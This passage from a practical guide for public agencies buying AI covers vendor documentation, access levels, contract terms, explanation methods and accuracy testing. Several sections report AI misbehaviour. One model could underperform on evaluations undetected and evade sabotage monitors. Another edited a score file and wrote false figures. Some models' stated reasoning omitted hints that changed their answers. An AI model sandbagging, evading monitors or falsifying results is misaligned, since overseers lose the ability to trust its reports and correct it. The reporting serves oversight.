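| Claimants with a fixed address | 1,800 | 1,710 | 95% |
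| Claimants with no fixed address | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| All | 2,000 | 1,800 | 90% |

(These figures are invented.) A vendor that reports only the bottom row may not know about the middle one. "Over 90% accurate in independent trials" is vague because it leaves out who ran the trials, which cases they used and how many cases there were.

The version history lets the agency check that the test results belong to the version it is buying. It should list each version's date, what changed and whether the vendor repeated its tests. If the vendor says "We continuously improve the model", the results are probably for a version it has already replaced.

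The agency needs written permission to run as many of its own test cases as it wants and to show the results to an outside expert. A vendor that answers this request vaguely usually offers a demonstration instead, in which the vendor picks the cases and the agency watches.

Talking to the people who built the model also helps. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) propose that an outside assessor interview everyone involved in a system, from its designers to its users, and examine its data, models and test results. They tried this on a document-tagging tool in a large private firm and a tool that allocates housing assistance for a public agency, then interviewed six experts. They report early evidence that the method finds problems specific to each system. However, they assume that a better process leads to better outcomes and don't try to show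 it. Good answers about process are therefore a reason to go on to testing but can't replace it.

### What each level of access makes testable

"The right to test" can mean anything from typing questions into a web page to holding a full copy of the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can only send queries and read the outputs are poorly equipped to find a model's faults. Auditors who have the weights can attack the model more effectively, study its internal workings and train it further to see what behavior emerges. The developer's documents and data also help them target their tests.

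*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) matches tests to levels of access. Black-box access covers queries and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access is complete access to the model. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, where testers can run any procedure on the model but can't copy its weights.

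For the agency, the practical differences are these:

| Access | What the agency can test | What it still can't find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Queries only | Accuracy on its own cases, overall and by group; whether an irrelevant change to a file alters the output | Why the model gave an output; how it treats inputs that nobody thought to try |
| Queries with output probabilities | Calibration (whether about 80% of the claims scored at 80% are in fact ineligible); the effect of flagging at a higher or lower score | The same |
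| Weights | How strongly each item on the form moves the score; signs of hidden triggers; the same version again years later | Where a learned pattern came from |
| Training data | Who is missing; how the vendor decided the labels; whether test cases were in the data | How the model performs on new cases |

Output probabilities are easy for a vendor to provide and worth insisting on. If the claim-flagging model returns only "flag" or "no flag", the vendor has chosen the balance between missed claims and false alarms, and the agency can't change it.

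A specialist who has the weights can calculate how much a slight change in each input would change the score. If changing a sensitive attribute changes the score a lot, the model may be discriminating. Tlaie and Farrell also list searching for backdoors (hidden phrases or patterns that make a model behave differently) and comparing a model before and after further training. That comparison is useful for the summariser because its vendor may have weakened the base model while adapting it.

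Tlaie and Farrell complain that most outside evaluation amounts to asking a machine whether it is safe. This is a fair worry about chatbots, but it doesn't apply to the claim-flagging model, because the agency can compare the model's flags with experienced officers' decisions. Their paper surveys methods and argues for a policy. It doesn't compare how many faults testers find at each level of access, so it doesn't show how much the weights would add. Most deployers can measure accuracy using queries that return probabilities, and few have staff who could do much with the weights. The best reason for an ordinary deployer to want a copy of the weights is that the vendor can't change that copy.

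Vendors also have a legitimate reason to refuse to share a model's weights, since anyone who gets a leaked copy has the product. Tlaie and Farrell consider theft a serious risk when testers work remotely. They prefer testing on the developer's premises but think it isn't feasible yet. De facto white-box access is a reasonable compromise if the stakes justify hiring a specialist.

Access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee access to its training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable "open" releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Its introduction mentions a Swiss public consortium that released a national model with its weights, data and training code, so developers can disclose this information.

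### How much developers disclose

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index (December 2025) gives a buyer some idea of which answers to expect. Of the 100 points that Wan and colleagues award, 12 cover how a company acquired its training data, including the main public, licensed, user-generated and synthetic sources. Another five cover the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether an outside party has access to it, and whether the description is detailed enough for someone to replicate the data.

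| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 31% | 15% |

Without IBM, the two averages fall to 25% and 8%. AI21 Labs disclosed nearly everything about where its data came from but nothing about what was in it, so a vendor that answers one question may not answer the other.

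Developers disclose more about tests. Twelve of the 13 published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. Only four both tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. All 13 keep a public change log, but six (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) have no published protocol for numbering and retiring versions, so a customer may learn that something changed without knowing which version it is using.

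Vendors may also deliver documents late or not at all. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google released Gemini 2.5 well before its model card, a short standard document on what a model is for and how it performed. A deployer should therefore make payment conditional on receiving the documents.

The scores are for each company's flagship model as of May 2025, and a small firm that sells claim-flagging software isn't in the index. They are a guide to what vendors volunteer, which is less than it used to be. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it approached agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024. Companies that sell mainly to businesses led by an especially wide margin on training inputs such as data and computing power, where they scored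 about five times as high as the rest. Customers' requests for information may be part of the reason, although the index can't show that.

### Rules that a buyer can lean on

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use. These must state the system's purpose, its accuracy and how that was measured, and known circumstances that could create risks. Where appropriate, they must also cover its performance for particular groups and relevant information about its training data. This covers most of the agency's first three requests. But these duties won't apply to benefits decisions until December 2027, so a European agency has to get the same information by contract before then.

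The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027. Developers must document a model for companies that build products on it and publish a summary of its training content. The documents go to the summariser's vendor, so the agency should ask the vendor to pass on what it can. The EU's template for the public summary includes a list of the top 10% of web domains by volume of scraped content. This list might show whether a model was trained on much material from the agency's country, but not whether a particular test question was in the data.

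Canadian departments have stronger rights over proprietary software. The April 2023 text of the Government of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the vendor to deliver every released version to the department for safekeeping. The government also keeps the right to access and test the system, and to bring in outside reviewers. With every version on hand, the department can run the same claims through the old and new models and see which outputs differ. The right to test applies only when a specific audit, investigation, court case or similar proceeding makes it necessary, so a department that wants to test before buying, or every quarter afterwards, should write that into the contract. The delivery rule is also hard to apply to large language models that run only on the developer's computers, because few developers would hand over a copy.

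US federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before deployment, even if the vendor gives them no access to the code, model or data. The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, sets this requirement and defines high-impact AI as AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights, safety or access to services. An agency without access can, for example, query the service and observe its outputs, or give evaluation data to the vendor and get the results back. An agency must stop a high-impact use that doesn't meet the memorandum's minimum practices, although small pilots are exempt and an agency's chief AI officer can grant written waivers.

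M-26-04, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in December 2025, adds minimum requirements for language models. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guidance, and a way for users to report bad outputs. The memorandum carries out an executive order on political neutrality in AI, so it focuses mainly on whether models are truthful and neutral. The documents would help the agency with its first request and perhaps its second, but none would show how well the summariser handles the agency's own files.

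### Querying the model or sending the vendor the cases

The two methods in M-25-21 differ in what the vendor learns and what it can do with that information. Suppose the agency has 1,000 past claims for which experienced officers have determined the right answer, and 100 of them are ineligible.

If the agency queries the model itself, the test answers stay within the agency. A vendor that hosts the model receives the claims but can't easily tell a test from ordinary use, and each output comes back immediately from the version customers get.

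If the agency sends the 1,000 claims to the vendor, the vendor knows it is being tested and has time to prepare. It could correct poor outputs by hand or train on the cases, but it could also improve its result less openly by running several versions of the model and reporting the best. Suppose it has 12 versions that each find 85% of ineligible claims in the long run and make their mistakes independently. Each will find about 85 of the agency's 100 ineligible claims, but the best of the 12 will find 90 or 91 on average. If the vendor reports that version's result, every number in the report is true, but the agency overestimates the model by five or six points. The vendor must be able to score the versions to pick the best one, so the agency should never send the answers with the claims.

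Sometimes the vendor has to run the test, perhaps because the agency can't connect to the service before it buys. The agency can then protect itself in several ways:

- send the claims without the officers' answers, and do the scoring itself
- ask for the output on every claim, with the version that produced it, instead of a summary
- set a deadline of a day or two
- hold back a few hundred claims, run them directly once it has access, and ask for an explanation if the model does clearly worse on them

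M-25-21 also encourages agencies to ensure that vendors don't rely on known test data to train their systems. But that advice is in a separate part on procurement and applies only "where practicable". An agency could fully comply with the testing rule and still give the vendor its only test set, including the answers.

If the vendor will install the model on the agency's own computers, the agency can test it without showing the vendor any claims. This is often realistic for a claim-flagging model, which may be a small file, but much less so for a large language model.

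### Contract terms in plain words

Six terms matter most. The time limits below are only examples.

| Subject | Draft wording |
| --- | --- |
| Notice of changes | The vendor will tell the agency in writing, 30 days ahead, before it changes the model, its built-in instructions, its filters or the score at which it flags a claim. |
| Fixed versions | The agency may keep using the version it tested for at least 12 months. The vendor will mark every output with the version that produced it. |
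| Logs | The vendor will give the agency a record of every input, output, time and version, in a form the agency can search. |
| Audit | The agency, or an expert it appoints, may test any version in use at any time, and may inspect the vendor's data and test records in confidence. |
| Test-data secrecy | The vendor will not use the agency's test cases to train, adjust or choose a model. It will not share them, and it will delete them within 30 days. |
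| Exit | The agency may leave without penalty if the model misses the agreed accuracy figures. The vendor will return the agency's data and logs, then delete its own copies. |

Vendors often offer to give notice of "material" changes, which lets them decide what is material. The wording above instead lists the parts of the system it covers. It needs an exception that allows same-day notice for urgent security fixes. Even with a good clause, the agency's monitoring should include checks for changes the vendor doesn't mention.

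The agency should ask the summariser's vendor to show it the base model developer's terms and the retirement date for the version in use. If the developer retires old versions after six months, the vendor can't honour a 12-month guarantee.

The exit clause depends on accuracy figures that both sides can check. The Digital Transformation Agency recommends acceptance criteria that are specific, objective and verifiable. An example is "The model will flag at least 85% of the ineligible claims in the agency's own test, and at least 80% in each listed group", provided that the contract names the groups and sets a minimum number of claims for each. "The model will perform to a high standard" has none of the three qualities. In the same guidance, the Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to establish who is liable if the product fails, what warranties the supplier gives, what records it will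 provide and what happens to agency data when the contract ends.

The secrecy clause should cover live claims as well as test cases. Under M-25-21, US contracts should bar vendors from using government data to train or improve their commercial products without the agency's express permission.

### When the vendor refuses

If a vendor won't provide records, the agency should first find out why. A vendor that is protecting trade secrets can often accept an independent expert who reads the records in confidence and reports only conclusions. A confidentiality agreement won't help if the vendor doesn't have the records, and a vendor that can't say who labelled its training data hasn't checked the labels either.

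More testing can make up for some refusals. If the vendor won't describe its training data, the agency can run a larger test with more claims from each group it is worried about. If the vendor won't share its own results, the agency loses little by relying on its own test. If the vendor won't give notice of changes, the problem is harder to work around, because the agency would have to repeat a short test every week or so for as long as it uses the model. No amount of testing on the agency's past decisions will reveal a fault that those decisions share, as the asthma case showed.

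Restricting a model's use works if the harm it could still cause is small and easy to reverse. The agency could keep using an undocumented summariser to find documents in a file, as long as the agency checks that caseworkers still open those documents before deciding.

A vendor that refuses all independent testing shouldn't get the contract for anything beyond low-stakes work. If a flag will stop someone's payments, the decision table also rules out a vendor that allows testing but withholds its records. The agency can go to another vendor, have its own analysts fit a simple points score to its past claims, or leave the task with caseworkers for now.

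## What explanations can and cannot show about a model

For the riskiest uses, the decision table allows an opaque model only if no interpretable model does well enough. The benefits agency should therefore find out whether it needs an opaque model before it considers how to explain one.

### Trying an interpretable model first

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that opaque models are often little or no more accurate than interpretable ones on structured data, such as tables with clearly defined columns for age or income. Claim forms produce this kind of data. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest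 within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences, and it predicts no arrest for everyone else.

COMPAS is weaker evidence about complex models than it looks. According to Rudin, experts designed it without any standard machine learning, and it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison mainly shows that keeping the model secret did not make it more accurate. Her work on predicting failures in New York's power grid is better evidence. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%, and the team gained more by reading its models to find mistakes in the data and then correcting them.

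Newer studies mostly support her on data in tables. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) tested an explainable boosting machine, which, like the newer pneumonia model, adds up a separate curve for each input. The explainable model scored 0.8430, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.8439 for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a neural network pretrained for tables. Target leakage means that some inputs give away the answer. If an opaque model seems far more accurate on the agency's claims, the agency should first check for leakage, such as a form field that officers fill in only after finding a claim ineligible.

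*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) changes the last step of a model like TabICL so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, with weights a person can read. Across 55 datasets, the modified model's accuracy was within 0.2% of TabICL's. But a neural network still determines which past cases count as similar, so the model is only partly interpretable.

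There is some evidence on the other side. *XNNTab* (2025) reports that a new kind of neural network beat the standard interpretable models on nearly all the datasets tested, and that on three of them XGBoost, an opaque method built from decision trees, did slightly better than the new network. Its developers present the new network as interpretable too, so they had a reason to want the older interpretable models to do worse. But small gaps do exist, and how much they matter depends on the task. With 5,000 ineligible and 45,000 eligible claims a year, losing one percentage point of sensitivity means missing 50 more ineligible claims, and losing one point of specificity means wrongly flagging 450 more eligible ones.

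Rudin proposes that organisations introducing an opaque model should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The agency can adopt this rule for itself by having an analyst fit several interpretable models to its past claims. It should try several because a dataset's characteristics are not always a good guide to which method will do best. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that these characteristics help predict the best method when the target is a number, but are a poorer guide when the task is to sort cases into classes.

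None of this helps much with images or free text. Rudin accepts that neural networks have a large advantage in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into them. A points score can't summarise a claim file. The agency could replace the summariser with a search tool that lists every letter by date and highlights the claimant's name, but that tool would do less.

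### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

If the agency keeps the opaque flagging model, the vendor will probably offer a feature attribution for each flag. This is a post-hoc explanation that divides the model's score among the items on the form. Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for sharing winnings among players who cooperated.

Imagine a model with only two inputs: whether the claimant moved house in the past year, and whether her declared income fails to match her tax record. It gives a score of 5 if neither is true, 15 for a move alone, 25 for a mismatch alone and 75 for both. Half of all claimants have moved, half have a mismatch, and the two are unrelated. The average scores are then:

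| What is known about the claimant | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 30 |
| She moved house | 45 |
| Her income doesn't match | 50 |
| Both | 75 |

The Shapley value of an item is the amount it adds to the average score when someone reveals it, averaged over every order in which the items could be revealed. If the move comes first, it adds 15 points (from 30 to 45) and the mismatch adds 30. If the mismatch comes first, it adds 20 and the move adds 25. So:

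- Shapley value of the move = (15 + 25) ÷ 2 = 20
- Shapley value of the mismatch = (30 + 20) ÷ 2 = 25

The two values add up to 45, which is the gap between this claimant's score and the average. With n items, the general formula for item i is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is any set of items that leaves out i, |S| is the number of items in it, v(S) is the average score when only those items are known, and the sum covers every such set. Twenty items have more than a million possible sets, so software often estimates the sum from a sample of them.

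Another method could give quite different numbers for the same claimant. If the agency changes one item at a time and reruns the model, removing the mismatch lowers her score by 60 points and removing the move lowers it by 50. Both methods are correct. The Shapley value divides the score among the items, while the rerun shows how the score would change if one fact were different.

### Correlated inputs

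The calculation above was easy because the two inputs were unrelated. Suppose instead that the model uses only whether the claimant has moved, scoring 50 for those who have and 10 for those who haven't. The form also records whether the claimant lives in temporary housing, but the model doesn't use that answer. Half of claimants live in temporary housing, and 90% of them have moved, compared with 10% of everyone else.

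For a claimant who has moved and lives in temporary housing, someone has to decide what the average score is when only her housing is known. One option is to fill in the unknown move from all claimants, which gives 30. The other is to fill it in from claimants in temporary housing, which gives 46, because most of them have moved. The Shapley values are:

| How the method fills in unknown items | Moved house | Temporary housing |
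| --- | --- | --- |
| From all claimants | 20 | 0 |
| From claimants who match on the known items | 12 | 8 |

The second row gives 8 points to an item the model never uses. An analyst who saw it could easily conclude that the model penalises people in temporary housing. The first row describes the model's calculation correctly, but the method behind it can feed the model combinations that never occur in real life, such as a newborn with a pension. A complex model's scores for those combinations may be meaningless. The agency should ask which method the vendor used, and shouldn't compare attributions from two vendors until it knows both methods.

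Rudin describes a real dispute of this kind. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in this data, so the simple model could use race even if COMPAS didn't. (COMPAS could still treat groups unequally without using race. ProPublica's model just couldn't show how COMPAS worked.)

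She also warns about simple models that stand in for opaque ones. A simple model that agrees with the agency's flagging model 90% of the time would give a different output for 5,000 of 50,000 claims, and even where the two agree, they may have used different inputs.

For image models, attribution is usually a heat map of the parts of the image that affected the output. In one of Rudin's examples, the heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph look almost the same, so the map shows which parts of the image the network used but not why it labelled the photograph a husky. A heat map can still expose an error. Rudin cites a network for reading X-rays that had used the word "portable" printed on the image, which indicates the type of equipment rather than the patient's condition. A heat map centred on that word would give a tester a good reason to cover it and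 run the model again.

### A language model's stated reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this text looks like an explanation of how the model reached its answer, researchers have tested whether it mentions what actually influenced the answer.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered each question first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it. A second language model judged whether the first model's written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

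In 10,276 such cases, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and size was a poor guide to it. It also depended on the hint:

| Hint | Reasoning that acknowledged it |
| --- | --- |
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% |
| An expert favours this answer | 53.9% |
| Hidden data in the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
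| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These figures depend heavily on the judge. A second method, which first searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to three other language models, put the overall rate at 82.6%. For the expert's opinion it gave 97.3% instead of 53.9%, probably in part because it counted any mention of the professor. Young didn't check either method against human labels. An earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues, which Young adapted, found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that more explicit hints, a changed model and a broader definition of acknowledgement explain the difference. These results don't support quoting a single "faithfulness rate" for language models, but in all of them some reasoning left out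 the hint that had changed the answer.

By a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A caseworker who sees only the summariser's final answer could therefore miss an influence described in the hidden reasoning.

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. One sign was that a model gave the same answer to two questions that required opposite answers, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not completely.

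The agency can run its own version of this test on the summariser. It could add a note saying that a supervisor suspects fraud to 100 old files, then count how often the summary becomes more hostile and how often the reasoning mentions the note.

### Reasoning that is getting harder to monitor

A good result on this test may not last. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on September 3 with its flagship model GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

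OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. It also found no sign of encoded reasoning hidden in ordinary text. On this evidence, an agency summarising claim files has little reason to fear sabotage, but it does have reason to repeat the planted-note test whenever the vendor changes the base model.

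Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report that Anthropic has raised concerns similar to OpenAI's about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind calls its newest frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, harder to monitor than earlier ones. They also report that Astra can complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. They propose five things that developers should disclose, including how faithful the reasoning is and how much harmful behaviour the monitors miss. Each of the three companies leaves out at least one of the five, though each item has been reported by at least one frontier developer. Outsiders can't verify most of these figures without the raw reasoning, which developers have reason to withhold because competitors could train their own models on it.

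### Research on model internals

Researchers can also study a language model's internal activity, meaning the numbers it computes as it runs. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a new method for this, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word the model can produce, the lens finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. To find these patterns, the team calculated how a small change in the activity at each stage of processing would shift the later output, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. Researchers can then use the lens to turn the activity at any point into a ranked list of words.

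The team then swapped some of these patterns to see whether the output changed. In one example from Anthropic's summary of the work, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through Claude's processing, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the answers to separate questions about the capital, language, continent and currency. This is better evidence than a model's own account of its reasoning, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and saw the output change.

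The lens has also exposed bad behaviour. In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance but edited the file of scores instead. The word "manipulation" appeared in the lens as the model wrote the false figures.

The method covers only part of what happens inside a model. The patterns make up less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity, and the basic lens misses concepts that take more than one token (a word or part of a word) to write. The patterns seem to matter for summaries, though. Without them, Claude still wrote fluently but summarised worse than a much smaller model.

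Few deployers can use the lens, because it requires access to the model's weights and internal activity. The agency can only send queries, and the summariser's vendor may be equally limited if it rents the base model from another company. Anthropic has released code for the lens and a demonstration for open-weight models, so an agency whose summariser runs on such a model could hire a specialist to try it. Other agencies can ask the developer whether it studied the model's internals before release, and what it found.

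### Three jobs for an explanation

Rules that require "an explanation" often don't say what it is for. A tester looking for errors, a caseworker reviewing a claim and a claimant who wants to appeal need different things:

| Job | Explanations that can do it | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Find errors during testing | Reading an interpretable model; attributions across many cases; study of internals, if a specialist has the weights; stated reasoning | The tester takes a lead for a finding |
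| Help a reviewer judge one case | The letter or record behind the output; an interpretable model's calculation; similar past cases with confirmed outcomes | The reviewer learns why the score is high and assumes that the claim is ineligible |
| Give reasons to the person affected | A reason that a person found in the file; an interpretable model's calculation; changes that would have led to a different result | The reason sounds plausible but had nothing to do with the decision |

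A tester can use explanations that are often wrong, because she will check them. If attributions on 1,000 claims give heavy weight to moving house, she can change that item on each claim, rerun the model and count the flags that disappear. She can also check whether the model wrongly flags frequent movers more often than other people.

A caseworker has to decide whether one claim is ineligible. An attribution that points to an income mismatch is useful if it leads her to open the tax record, which may show that the claimant changed jobs in March. For the summariser, a page reference beside each statement would help her more than a paragraph of reasoning. (Whether explanations actually improve reviewers' decisions is something only experiments with reviewers can settle.)

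### What the EU's highest court requires

In Europe, the claimant's right to reasons is also a legal matter. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, case C-203/22) concerned a woman who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because an automated credit assessment rated her as not creditworthy. She asked for the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced it, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weighting, and otherwise relied on trade secrecy. But the score it sent her showed very good credit standing.

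The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions that significantly affect them and are based solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. Organizations must provide this explanation even when the model is complex. It has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough.

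The court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result, but left that decision to the Austrian court. A deployer can work this out even for an opaque model, as long as it can rerun the model with changed inputs. However, there may be more than one change that would have altered the result. If the two-input model flags claims that score 50 or more, a claimant who scored 75 would not have been flagged if she hadn't moved or if her income had matched. Either change alone would have been enough. If the agency tells her only about the move, the explanation is true but she can't act on it, so the agency should tell her about both.

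Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This overrides an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

A deployer in the EU should not promise a vendor complete secrecy. The contract should require the vendor to help answer requests and allow reruns with changed inputs. The words "actually applied" also make it risky to send a claimant a language model's own account of a decision, because that account may leave out what changed the answer. The ruling covers only decisions made solely by automated means, but a claimant needs an accurate reason just as much when a caseworker makes the final decision.

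### Testing the explanation itself

A deployer should treat an explanation as a source of hypotheses to test. The explanation also needs its own validation, since a method that works on credit scores may fail on benefit claims. One way to do this is to ask whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures this as:

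simulatability gain = accuracy of predictions with the explanation − accuracy without it

Suppose the agency takes 300 old claims, changes one item on each and reruns the flagging model. One group of analysts sees the original claims, the model's original outputs and the changes, but not the new outputs, and predicts which changed claims the model will flag. A second group does the same with the explanation. The groups should be made up of different people, because anyone who did both rounds would remember the claims. If the first group is right on 210 claims (70%) and the second on 246 (82%), the gain is 12 percentage points. If the second group is right on only 213, the gain is one point, and the explanation is nearly useless, however sensible it sounds.

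*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* finds that language models' explanations of their own answers help predict their behaviour. This is compatible with Young's results, because an explanation can omit a planted hint and still contain useful information about how the model handles similar questions. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses much the same test to compare models' own explanations with feature attributions put into words, so the agency could use that test to choose between methods.

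A high gain doesn't prove that the explanation describes the real cause. If most people in temporary housing have moved, an explanation based on temporary housing may predict flags well even when the model is using the move instead. To tell which one causes the flag, the agency has to change the housing item, leave the move unchanged, and see whether the flag disappears.

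## Measuring accuracy on your own cases

Rerunning the flagging model with one item changed helps an analyst see what the model responds to, but not how often its flags are right. To measure that, the benefits agency has to run the model on claims whose correct answers it has established itself and count the mistakes. The vendor's 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity can't replace that count because they come from other people's claims.

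### Designing the test

The test has six steps:

1. Write down the decision that the output will affect, and which errors would cost most.
2. Draw a random sample of recent claims from everything the agency received.
3. Have experienced officers decide each claim without seeing the model's output.
4. Fix the pass marks in writing before anyone runs the model.
5. Run the model once, in the version and set-up that caseworkers will use.
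6. Report the counts, with an interval for each percentage and separate results for each group that matters.

The consequences of errors determine what counts as a good result. The agency may accept many wrong flags to miss fewer ineligible claims if a flag only puts a claim in a queue, but it can't if a flag stops payments.

The sample should come from all claims, including those with blank fields and those that nobody investigated. Claims from last year's completed investigations would be easier to collect, but somebody already suspected most of them. Recent claims reflect the current law, and the vendor can't have trained the model on claims newer than its training data.

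The officers should use everything now known about a claim, but the model should get only the file as it stood on the day the model would have scored the claim. A later letter from the fraud team, for example, would give the model information that it won't have in real use. The officers also mustn't see the model's flags. An officer who knows that the model flagged a claim will probably search that file more thoroughly, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

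The agency has to set pass marks before it sees results, because people who have already announced a launch date are likely to find almost any result acceptable. Its draft contract requires the model to flag at least 85% of ineligible claims overall and at least 80% in each listed group. The contract also needs a minimum specificity, say 88% of eligible claims left unflagged, since a model can catch every ineligible claim by flagging every claim. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance for banks, results outside set thresholds may be a reason to adjust or rebuild a model. The guidance also calls for experts to challenge the model, and they must be independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. At the agency, that probably rules out the manager who chose the vendor.

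The same steps work for the summariser only when a question about a summary has a right answer, such as whether the summary mentions a particular letter. Its other outputs need different checks.

### Results on 1,000 claims

Suppose the agency draws 1,000 claims and its officers find 100 of them ineligible. The model flags 80 of those and 135 of the other 900:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
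| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ineligible | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Eligible | 135 | 765 | 900 |
| All | 215 | 785 | 1,000 |

The agency can then set its own results beside the vendor's:

| Measure | Calculation | Agency's test | 95% interval | From the vendor's figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% | 71.1% to 86.7% | 90% |
| Specificity | 765 ÷ 900 | 85% | 82.5% to 87.2% | 90% |
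| Positive predictive value | 80 ÷ 215 | 37.2% | 31.0% to 43.8% | 50% |

The vendor never reported the 50%. It follows from the vendor's two percentages and the prevalence, which is the share of all claims that are ineligible:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With a prevalence of 10%, the positive predictive value is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. If the vendor had tested its model on claims of which half were ineligible, the same sensitivity and specificity would have given 90%. A positive predictive value in a brochure can't be interpreted unless the vendor also states what share of the test claims were ineligible.

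Over a year of 50,000 claims, the differences look like this:

| | From the vendor's figures | From the agency's test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flags | 9,000 | 10,750 |
| Wrong flags | 4,500 | 6,750 |
| Ineligible claims missed | 500 | 1,000 |

The model misses both pass marks. Caseworkers would open nearly three flagged files for every ineligible claim they found, and the agency would miss twice as many ineligible claims as it had expected. If flags only add claims to a queue, the agency might still want the model at a lower price or with a different cut-off score. (It would need to test a new cut-off on fresh claims, because one chosen to suit these 1,000 claims will look better on them than on others.) If flags stop payments, 6,750 eligible claimants a year would lose money they were due, and the agency should reject the model.

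Overall accuracy would have hidden all this. The model is right on 845 of the 1,000 claims (84.5%), but a model that flagged none of them would be right on 90%.

### How far to trust the percentages

Another sample of 1,000 claims would have given slightly different results. A 95% interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true figure in about 95 of every 100 samples. The Wilson interval, a good choice for percentages, is:

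interval = [ p + z²/2n ± z × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

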